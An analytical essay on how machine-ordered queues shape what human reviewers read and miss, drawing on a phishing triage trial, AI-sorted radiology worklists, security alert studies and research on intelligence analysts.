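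An organisation could separate the effect of rank from that of sequence by having half of its reviewers work from the bottom of the queue upwards, with the ranks still visible. In a queue of 100 reports, the report at rank 10 would be the tenth case for one group and the ninety-first for the other. Its content and displayed rank would be the same for both groups, so any consistent difference in their judgements would come from the sequence. Adding breaks at random times would help to show which sequential effect was responsible, because a break relieves tiredness and seems to weaken contrast but does not change how rare true leads are.

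## Reviewers given queues that a machine has put in order

When software sorts a queue, the cases it rates as serious reach reviewers sooner, and the rest usually wait longer. Reviewers who see the software's verdicts also seem to miss more of the threats it wrongly marks harmless. The best evidence for this comes from a randomized trial with security analysts. The trial could also have shown how order alone affects judgement, but the published results don't include that.

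### Three versions of one queue

Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails. Security analysts then pick out the phishing attempts, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft AI agent that makes a first judgement of each email and gives a short reason. Microsoft has since begun to extend this agent to alerts about user accounts and cloud services.

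In the trial, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails as malicious or harmless. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created errors by giving some emails a false verdict and an explanation borrowed from another email. Each queue contained five malicious emails, one of them labeled harmless, and 20 harmless emails, one of them labeled malicious.

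Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The labelled group (56) first saw the five emails the agent had marked malicious, then the 20 it had marked harmless, along with its verdicts and reasons. Bono also told this group how often each kind of verdict was right. The unlabelled group (59) saw the emails in the same order, but without verdicts or any mention of AI.

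| Comparison | What differs | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled and control | Order | The effect of the order on people who don't know its source |
| Labelled and unlabelled | Verdicts, reasons and knowledge of the agent | The effect of knowing what the software thinks |
| Labelled and control | All of these | The combined effect |

Analysts in the unlabelled group had no reason to trust the order until they noticed that most of the threats came first. Any difference from the control group would therefore come mainly from sequential effects, such as contrast between neighbouring emails or the rarity of threats after the fifth. But Bono doesn't report this group's accuracy, either overall or by position in the queue, and uses the group only to work out why analysts with the agent found threats faster.

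### Where the extra speed came from

Bono calculated that analysts with the agent could identify up to 6.5 times as many threats per minute as the control group if the agent were always right and they read only the emails it flagged. In the trial, analysts judged all 25 emails. Microsoft's product closes the emails it marks harmless without an analyst reading them.

Much of the gain comes from removing harmless emails. About one in 8.5 reported emails was malicious, so a perfect filter would let analysts see 8.5 times as many threats per email without working any faster. The gain is smaller when threats are more common or the agent makes mistakes. In the table, 80% accuracy means that the agent flags 80% of threats and that 80% of its flags are right.

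| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's accuracy | Threats found per minute, compared with control | Share of the gain from skipping emails marked harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The larger share comes from shortening the queue, although Bono attributes it to the agent's ability to prioritize the queue. If analysts read everything, putting the threats first only helps them find the threats sooner.

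Over the whole queue, the labelled group spent 53% more time than the control group on each malicious email. They spent 24% less on each harmless one and 11% less overall, though the last two differences could be due to chance. Bono's table of times appears to mix units, so only the percentages are usable.

Analysts who skip the emails marked harmless will miss any threats the agent has mislabelled. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 200 of them malicious, and the agent is 80% accurate. It flags 160 threats and 40 harmless emails, and marks the other 800 emails harmless, including 40 threats. Based on the labelled group's results, analysts would recognise about 141 of the 160 flagged threats. If they also read the other 800 emails, they would find about 22 more.

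Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails marked harmless has little benefit. That is reasonable if 22 threats matter less than the time needed to read 800 emails, but an organisation that must catch every threat might disagree.

### Which mistakes the analysts caught

The next table shows how often analysts called each kind of email malicious. Only the labelled group saw the verdicts.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Labelled group | Control group |
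|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Harmless (false) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Malicious (false) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |

The labelled group missed 46% of the threats that the agent had wrongly marked harmless, compared with 17% for the control group. A "harmless" verdict made analysts much less likely to call an email malicious, whether or not the verdict was right. A "malicious" verdict made them only slightly more likely to do so, and that increase could be due to chance.

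Bono takes this as evidence that analysts did not simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts. But each analyst saw only one false alarm, so the margin of error on the 6-point difference is about 19 percentage points. The trial therefore can't rule out a substantial effect.

Analysts had good reason to rely on the agent's verdicts that emails were harmless. Bono had told the labelled group that these verdicts were right 95% of the time. Analysts' pay depended on speed and on a score that gave four points for recognising a threat and one for recognising a harmless email. To maximise that score, an analyst should call an email malicious only if the chance that it is exceeds one in five. An analyst who starts from a chance of one in 20 needs fairly strong evidence to overrule the agent.

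The same reasoning can't explain why malicious verdicts had so little effect. They were right 80% of the time, so an analyst trying to maximise the score should have needed even stronger evidence to reject one. They may have had little effect because a malicious verdict gives the analyst something to check, such as a suspicious link, while a harmless verdict mostly means that the agent found nothing.

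Relying on the harmless verdicts also prevented many false alarms. Over a queue of 25 emails, the labelled group raised about four fewer false alarms on the emails correctly marked harmless and missed about 0.3 more threats among those wrongly marked harmless. The group avoided roughly 14 false alarms for each extra threat it missed.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found a similar trade-off when radiologists read mammograms with AI support. The share of cancers they caught fell by 7%, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose by 28%. They also took 38% less time. The set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so the changes may not be the same size there.

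### What the phishing trial leaves open

Some of the extra misses may have come from the prevalence effect rather than the verdicts. In the labelled group, the threat wrongly marked harmless always came after the first five emails, among 19 that really were harmless. In the control group, it could come anywhere, and the other threats were spread throughout the queue.

The unlabelled group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its results could show whether the order or the verdicts caused this. The verdicts were the cause if the group missed about 17% of these threats, and the order was the cause if it missed closer to 46%.

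The trial also provides little evidence of how far down a queue analysts would read. They had to record a decision on every email before moving on, so they couldn't skip any or stop early. With only 25 emails, they may have tired less than they would over a full shift.

The control group probably did better on the invented errors than it would on real ones. The agent had originally recognised every threat that Bono relabelled as harmless. Threats that the agent actually misses may look more innocent, and unaided analysts might miss more than 17% of them.

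But the invented errors also make it easier to isolate the effect of the software's verdict. In ordinary records, software tends to miss difficult cases, so when reviewers miss them too, it is hard to tell whether the verdict or the difficulty is the reason. Here both groups judged emails from the same small set, and only the labelled group saw the false verdicts.

### Who waits longer when software sorts X-rays

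Hospitals provide more evidence on waiting times, because radiologists often work through a list of scans that AI has sorted. Sorting doesn't give radiologists more time to read scans, so other patients wait longer when one is moved forward.

*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated about a million X-rays using data from a Hamburg hospital. It compared reading in order of arrival with an AI order that put the most urgent findings first. It also tested the AI order with a waiting limit, after which an X-ray moved to the front. The table gives the minutes until the radiologist finished the report.

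| X-ray | Measure | Order of arrival | AI order | AI order with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | Average | 80 | 36 | 39 |
| Collapsed lung | Longest | 890 | 1,178 | 979 |
| Normal | Average | 80 | 114 | 114 |
| Normal | Longest | 940 | 2,093 | 1,412 |

The average wait for patients with a collapsed lung fell by more than half, but the longest wait grew. The AI missed 18% of collapsed lungs, and some of those X-rays went to the back of the list. Limiting how long an X-ray could wait removed most of the increase in the longest wait and raised the average by only three minutes. An organisation could apply the same limit to other queues, but it would help only if reviewers got through enough of the queue to read the old cases.

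Urgent cases can also wait longer when no AI tool looks for them. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, modelled a radiologist reading brain scans with one AI tool for blocked arteries and another for one type of bleeding. Patients with a second type of bleeding, which neither tool looked for, waited considerably longer than they would have without AI. Some of them benefited when the bleeding tool mistakenly flagged their scans as the type it was looking for.

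A tool set to flag too many scans can be of little help to any patient. When the model included only the tool for blocked arteries, making it more sensitive at first shortened waits for patients with blocked arteries. Past a certain point, false alarms filled the front of the queue. Those patients' waits began to rise again, and the average delay for bleeding patients grew from under 15 minutes to about 50.

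### Waiting times in working hospitals

Results from real departments depend on how long the queue was and how radiologists had been ordering it. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) compared head scans that AI had flagged for bleeding with those it hadn't. Among outpatients, radiologists opened flagged scans after 70 minutes on average and the others after 674. Among emergency patients, the averages were 72 and 85 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists already read emergency scans quickly, so the software could do little to speed them up. These comparisons don't show how much the software delayed the unflagged scans.

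The software may need to change the order of the list. According to the library record for *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, a study of head scans found that pop-up notices and flags had no effect on waiting time. When staff used the flags to reorder the list, scans with suspected bleeding waited 12.0 minutes and the others waited 15.5.

But labels were enough to change the reading order in *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow* (2025). Two radiologists in South Korea began to see an AI score for bleeding beside each scan in their worklist, and could choose what to read next. Kendall's tau between arrival order and reading order, which is 1 when the two match and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.61 to 0.01. Scans with bleeding moved from about seventh in the day's reading order to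 first or second. The study compared two successive 35-day periods, so other changes could have contributed.

The largest trial suggests an earlier reading doesn't always help the patient. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays from five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the AI alerted staff to abnormal X-rays so that these could be reported first. Radiologists and other reporting staff could see the AI's marks on the images on all days, so the trial isolated the effect of prioritizing.

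The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The fastest quarter of reports took less than 6.6 hours on prioritized days and less than 15.8 on other days. The slowest quarter took more than 93 hours on prioritized days and more than 99 on others, so there is no sign that the slowest reports became slower. But these figures combine flagged and unflagged X-rays, so some patients could still have waited longer.

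Using AI to prioritize X-rays made no clear difference to how soon patients had a more detailed scan (a median of 53 days either way) or a cancer diagnosis (44 days compared with 46). Saving 13 hours on a report matters little if the patient then waits weeks for the next step. Woznitza and colleagues advise against this use of AI in this setting.

Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, had eight radiologists at a hospital in Singapore read 1,054 X-rays in order of arrival and later read the same ones in an order set by AI. Even for normal X-rays, the average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 826 minutes to 88. But the researchers introduced a report-writing tool along with the AI order, and the tool cut the median time spent on each X-ray from two minutes to about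 half a minute. They warn that normal cases may wait longer in departments with fewer staff.

### Missed cases at the back of the queue

The English hospital trial found a pattern similar to that in the phishing trial, but the cause is less certain. Of the 558 patients diagnosed with lung cancer, the AI had called 503 patients' X-rays abnormal, and the people reporting them agreed in 450 cases (89%). The AI had called the other 55 normal, and the reporters found something abnormal in only 22 of those (40%).

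When both the AI and the reporter called the X-ray normal, the median time to diagnosis was 177 days, compared with 38 when both called it abnormal. The order of the worklist can account for only a few days of that delay. The reporters may have relied on the AI's marks, but cancers that the AI misses are probably also harder for people to see. Woznitza and colleagues can't separate these explanations because the marks were visible on every day of the trial.

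The two South Korean radiologists did better, catching both bleeds that the AI missed and rejecting all four of its false alarms, but two misses are too few to support a general conclusion. The radiologists were also about 99% accurate before they had the software, whereas the phishing control group misjudged about a third of ordinary harmless emails. People who are less sure of their own judgement probably give more weight to a machine's verdict.

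In Singapore, radiologists removed at least one of the AI's suggested findings from 47% of X-rays but added a missed finding to only 3%. This could mean that people check software's findings more carefully than they look for ones it missed, as in the phishing trial. It could also mean that this AI raised many false alarms and missed little. Sridharan and colleagues didn't assess accuracy, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

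Some systems, such as Microsoft's phishing product, remove human review of low-priority cases. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* tested this with images of the eye. When no specialist looked at the images that AI had cleared, the system caught fewer cases of two of the three diseases studied. A more cautious setting recovered some of the missed cases of diabetic eye disease with little extra reading. For age-related macular degeneration, it recovered few of the missed cases and required much more reading.

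### Security alerts and machine readers

Security software produces so many alerts that analysts may have time to review only a fraction of them, and a poor order can then do more harm than a random one. *CT0* (2026) replayed nearly 1.6 million alerts, combined into 47,064 groups, and assumed that analysts could review about a quarter of the groups. A random order would therefore show them about a quarter of the groups linked to attacks. Ordering by the number of alerts showed them 42.4%, while the AI model's order showed them only 6.0%. The model had little information beyond the type of alert and a rough count.

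An AI system can also investigate alerts and dismiss some before a person sees them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested such systems on 1,247 alerts. The existing approach that scored best on a measure balancing misses against false alarms missed 40.4% of attacks, while a redesigned system missed 3.1%. Earlier systems often dismissed an attack after their searches returned no records, whereas the redesigned one always found some records before deciding about an attack. Analysts who see only the alerts such a system passes on depend heavily on these design choices.

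These tests measured software without human reviewers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, also lists several methods for prioritizing alerts that researchers had tested only in simulations. Neither the tests nor the simulations show how analysts divide their attention among the remaining alerts.

The order in which a language model receives items affects how it ranks them. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, gave three small models the same lists of 25 films or books in 20 random orders. Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings averaged 0.58 to 0.70, which means that two rankings of the same list ordered 15% to 21% of pairs differently. Combining the rankings from three shuffles reduced this to between 10% and 14%, but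 took three times as many model runs. The direction of the bias varies between models. One of these three favoured items that came late in its input, whereas the model in *ResRank* (2026) did best when the more relevant items came early, and reversing that order lowered its average score by more than 6 points. Training on shuffled lists doesn't fully solve the problem, according to *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026). If an organisation gives a language model reports that other software has already sorted, the model's ranking may therefore partly repeat the earlier one.

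## Intelligence analysts and the queue of reports

The best direct evidence on how intelligence analysts choose what to read comes from a study of ten analysts in the late 1990s. Those who read the fewest documents made all the mistakes in the briefings, but the researchers didn't vary the documents' rank. Later work has mostly tested or discussed software that helps analysts, and it didn't vary rank either. We therefore have to infer how rank affects analysts from studies of other people and from how closely an analyst's task resembles the tasks in those studies.

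### Two thousand documents about a rocket

Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, watched professional analysts with 7 to 30 years of experience work on an unfamiliar question. Managers had picked them as among the best in their divisions, according to a longer account of the same study, *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 1999). The analysts had to explain why the European rocket Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight in June 1996, and what the consequences were. The cause was a software error in code reused from an older, slower rocket.

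Each session lasted three to four hours, including training and interviews. The analysts searched about 2,000 documents, mostly press reports. About 60% dealt with the accident, 35% gave background and 5% were irrelevant. The researchers judged nine documents especially good: the official inquiry's report and eight detailed articles that credible outlets published after it.

The analysts typed keyword queries and got back a list of dates and titles, which they could sort by relevance or by date. They thought aloud as they worked, then gave a spoken briefing. The results cover only eight analysts because one investigated the wrong satellite failure and another, who relied on printed documents, had no working printer.

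Participant 5, who had 17 years of experience, first searched for the European Space Agency and got 725 documents. Once he had found the date of the accident, he limited the search to documents published after 1 June 1996, which left 419. He ran no more keyword searches. He opened 28 documents, 24 of them relevant, and relied mainly on three.

Patterson and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what he missed. According to their text, he opened six of the nine best documents, and his searches never returned the other three. According to their tables, his final search returned seven of the nine, and he opened only two. Either way, he missed at least three, and none of the analysts realised that they had missed any.

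The others worked in much the same way. They added conditions until the list looked manageable, chose documents by title and date, and based their briefings on one to four of them.

### Reading depth and errors

The table combines several of the researchers' tables and lists the analysts by how many documents they read. The researchers checked each briefing on 20 points, and the last column shows how many the analyst got wrong.

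| Participant | Minutes spent | Documents in final search | Documents read | Best nine: in final search | Best nine: read | Points wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 44 | 29 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 24 | 22 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 32 | 184 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 27 | 194 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 73 | 66 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 68 | 169 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 96 | 419 | 28 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
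| 2 | 73 | 161 | 29 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The three analysts who read the least made all six errors. If errors were unrelated to how much the analysts read, that would happen about one time in 56. Patterson and colleagues warn against relying on such calculations because they designed the study to look for patterns, not to test them.

They think some analysts found better documents because they were more persistent, spending longer and opening more. They considered nine other explanations, including search skill and prior knowledge, and found little support for any. But eight people are too few to rule much out. Two of the analysts who made no errors, participants 4 and 7, knew before they started that the guidance software was at fault.

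Participant 8 read none of the best documents but made no errors. The analyst said they had worded claims as things others had reported. This caution may have kept the briefing accurate, but the briefing left out 11 of the 20 points.

Participant 6 made the most errors but was "very confident" because the sources agreed. One error was the claim that the explosion had ended a scientific programme whose four satellites were on board. A scientist had said so in an article published the day after the accident, but according to reports seven months later, all four satellites would be rebuilt. Analysts can't detect a later correction from agreement among early reports, and none of them based their stated confidence on having looked for one.

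The table also shows at which stage analysts missed the best documents. Eight analysts could each have read nine, or 72 in all. Their final searches missed 29 of these and returned 43, of which the analysts read 14 and passed over 29. A better order could have helped only with the documents they passed over.

Dates and titles helped the analysts somewhat in choosing what to read. They read about 9% of the documents in their final lists, including about 33% of the best ones.

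### Why this study can't measure the effect of rank

The software listed documents by relevance unless the analyst changed the order. Participant 9's final search returned 29 documents, and he opened the third, which was about a launch failure in 1994. He was surprised that the list wasn't in date order, so he re-sorted it. He glanced at the first document in the new order, then picked the 14th by its title and read it carefully. He then decided he could answer the question.

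Other analysts often sorted by date too, including participant 5, who wanted to start with a late article and work backwards. The software's ranking therefore had little chance to influence them. This is weak evidence that analysts ignore rankings, because the researchers had shown them how to sort by date, and a modern ranking might be more useful than the software's. The researchers also never moved a document to a different rank.

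The study suggests that analysts stop early for reasons other than time. They spent between 24 and 96 minutes on the analysis. Most stopped when they felt able to answer the question, although foraging theory suggests that someone with a single list and time to spare should keep reading. They regarded the question as a minor request and said that they would check more sources for an important briefing. Participant 6 looked at the remaining titles and concluded that they would add nothing new.

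### Later tests of software for analysts

Hoye, Caylor and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Trust and Automation in an Intelligence Analyst Decisional Guidance Paradigm*, tested automated guidance on a much larger group. They randomly assigned 458 people to one of three ways of annotating text, then gave them three simulated intelligence tasks. People who trusted the software more performed better. The abstract doesn't say who the participants were, but a group that large is unlikely to have been working analysts.

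The researchers assigned the annotations at random but did not randomly assign how much people trusted the software, so people may have done better because they trusted it, or trusted it because it was helping them. Trust should also help only when the guidance is right. In Bono's phishing-queue trial, security analysts who saw false "harmless" verdicts missed more threats than those who saw none.

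Other work aims to make analysts' judgements of reports more consistent. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that analysts may value a report differently from their colleagues, from their own earlier decisions and from the rules they learned in training. Labib, Chakhar and colleagues built a tool for British military signals intelligence that learns each analyst's preferences and combines several analysts' scores (*Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems*, 2022). In their trials, it made both individuals and teams more effective and efficient.

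Combining analysts' scores removes disagreement more reliably than it removes bias. Suppose four analysts score a report from a new source, each with a random error of about 10 points, and all undervalue reports from that source by 8 points. Averaging their scores halves the random error to about 5 points but leaves the 8-point bias. Averaging also won't correct the scores if all four undervalue a report because software ranked it low.

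Professional analysts from British, American and international agencies helped develop the research in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Intelligence Analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023). The paper's software helps people interpret information and form hypotheses, which they mostly do after choosing what to read.

The Alan Turing Institute, a British centre for data science and AI, consulted stakeholders about using machine learning to triage and prioritise information. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the institute concluded that machine learning could help analysts with large volumes of data, but that how analysts handle its output depends heavily on their working environment. Anna Knack, the lead author, said it was difficult to tell analysts enough about a model's performance for them to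 trust it appropriately. Consultations can't measure how much a ranking changes what analysts read.

Measuring this is hard. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, reports that structured experiments to measure how AI affects analysts were less helpful than the researchers had hoped. Few military staff are free to take part in controlled tests, so the samples may be too small to give clear results.

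### Reports that arrive without a query

Unlike a search engine, a recommender chooses items for someone who may not have asked for anything. Stray (2023), in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, considers how recommenders might work for intelligence analysts. One American research programme aims to produce a daily report for each analyst, similar to the president's daily intelligence briefing. Software would first have to pick the relevant new reports, then summarise them.

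Commercial recommenders learn mostly from clicks, reading time and similar behaviour. If the software treats each opened report as a sign of value, a report with an early lead could keep gaining readers because of that lead, as in the inverted music chart. A whole community of analysts could then end up reading the same reports for no good reason.

Stray expects existing corrections for this kind of bias to be adequate. That seems optimistic for a small agency or specialised team, where only a few analysts may ever see a particular report, often at only one rank.

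His second concern is that analysts help decide what an agency collects. If a recommender leads them to read mostly about one group, they may ask for more information on that group, and the next batch of reports will contain more about it. He quotes Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, who argued that policymakers' repeated requests before the 2003 invasion of Iraq had concentrated American intelligence work on certain questions, and that the resulting volume of reporting made those problems look bigger than they were. A recommender could have the same effect without any political pressure.

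Stray proposes that people rate a sample of the software's output against existing standards for analytic quality. Developers could also train a model to predict these ratings, as social media companies do with user surveys. Rating would take skilled staff time, and it is unclear who would do it. The ratings would also not cover reports the recommender had passed over, unless people rated some of those too.

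It is hard to tell how widely agencies already use such systems. The US National Security Agency's recent statements, which DiMolfetta reported, are mainly about what it hopes AI will do. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 report by the campaign group Privacy International, concluded that intelligence agencies are "likely" using AI to summarise, translate and pick out key information from large amounts of data. The report focuses on Britain, and its wording suggests an inference rather than official confirmation.

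### How a queue differs from a results page

The table compares a typical web search with an analyst's machine-prioritized queue. Real tasks vary, and the task of the Ariane analysts, who wrote their own queries, was somewhere between the two.

| Feature | Web search | Analyst's queue |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the list | The searcher's own query, which is easy to change | A standing filter or someone else's request |
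| Items worth reading | One is often enough | Many, and each may matter separately |
| Time | The searcher decides | A shift or a deadline |
| Responsibility for a miss | Usually the searcher's own loss | Other people may suffer, and the analyst may have to explain it |
| Feedback | Often within seconds | Months later, or never |
| People trying to influence the order | Usually want to rank high | May want to rank low |

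An analyst who can't reword the query has less reason to give up on a poor list. The Ariane analysts had a query box, but they narrowed their searches and seldom started new ones, even when they said aloud that they should. A new search erased their sorting and their record of what they had opened, which gave them a reason to avoid starting one.

The number of useful reports depends on the question. Dstl distinguishes puzzles, which have checkable answers, from mysteries, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years. One satellite image might solve a puzzle, but no single report settles a mystery. About 1,200 of the documents in the Ariane database dealt with the accident, so it was easy to find a relevant one but hard to find the few that corrected the others. An analyst who stops after the first good report, as a web searcher sensibly might, is likely to miss those few.

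Analysts may not have time to read everything. Patterson and colleagues describe an analyst who had 24 hours to report on a country's command structure and whose search returned 42,000 documents. He estimated that he could scan 15,000 of them in a day, or about 36%. The order in which he read them would largely determine which ones he saw.

Having to account for misses might encourage analysts to read further down the queue, as it may for some professional searchers, but it could also discourage them. An analyst who skips a report at rank 150 can say that the software rated it unimportant, an excuse that isn't available for a report at rank 3. If managers accept that excuse, concentrating on the top of the queue is safest for the analyst, even if it isn't best for the agency.

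Feedback helps people learn how much to trust a ranking. A web searcher who opens a poor top result finds out almost immediately. Dstl points out that people who act on intelligence rarely know what would have happened if they had acted differently. Analysts may also never learn that an unread report was important. They could therefore trust a poor ranking for years, or keep distrusting a good one after a single memorable failure.

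Adversaries make low ranks more dangerous for intelligence analysts than for web users, for whom a low-ranked page is usually just less useful. A shop that wants customers tries to get its page to the top, where people soon notice if it is bad. Someone planning an attack would rather have reports about it near the bottom. If they know or guess that the software looks for certain words, they can avoid those words. They could also send many meaningless messages that score highly, which would push the real ones down. In either case, the reports most worth reading could rank lower because of what they contain.

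### Sixty reports out of two hundred

Suppose 200 reports arrive each day, 20 of them matter, and an analyst has time to read 60. If she picks 60 at random, she will find 6 that matter on average. If software puts 12 of the 20 in the first 60 and she reads those, she will find twice as many, though 8 that matter will still go unread.

Random reading is a rather low standard for comparison. Analysts can scan titles and dates instead, and the Ariane analysts did better than chance that way. The software is worth having only if it beats what analysts would otherwise do, or does as well in less time.

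The kinds of reports she misses also matter. If she reads at random, she misses more, 14 a day on average, but the mix changes each day. The 8 she misses when using the software are likely to have something in common, such as an unfamiliar source or unusual wording. Suppose 5 of the 8 are about a new armed group, and the software ranks all reports about that group below 60.

| Chance of seeing no report about the new group | One day | Five days |
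|---|---|---|
| Read 60 at random | 16% | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Read the software's first 60 | 100% | 100% |

The figures for five days assume 5 such reports among each day's 200. Someone reading at random would almost certainly come across the group within a week, but the analyst who follows the software never would, even though she finds twice as many important reports overall. The problem would not show up in her record or in software that learned from it.

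She could instead read the first 50 and choose her last ten at random from the other 150. Suppose one of the reports ranked 51 to 60 matters. The first 50 then contain 11 that matter and the other 150 contain 9, so ten chosen at random would include an average of 0.6. She would find an average of 11.6 a day instead of 12, but she would have a 30% chance each day of reading something about the new group, and an 83% chance over five days.

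The random choices would also give her agency a rough idea of what the software misses. In five days she would read 50 of them and find about three that matter, or 6%. At that rate, about 9 of the 150 reports left unread each day would matter. The agency would need several weeks for a reasonable estimate, because three is a small number.

All of this assumes that she recognises an important report when she reads it. If she knows that ten of her reports come from the bottom of the list, she may expect nothing from them and read them less carefully. The agency could mix them into the rest of her queue without showing their ranks.
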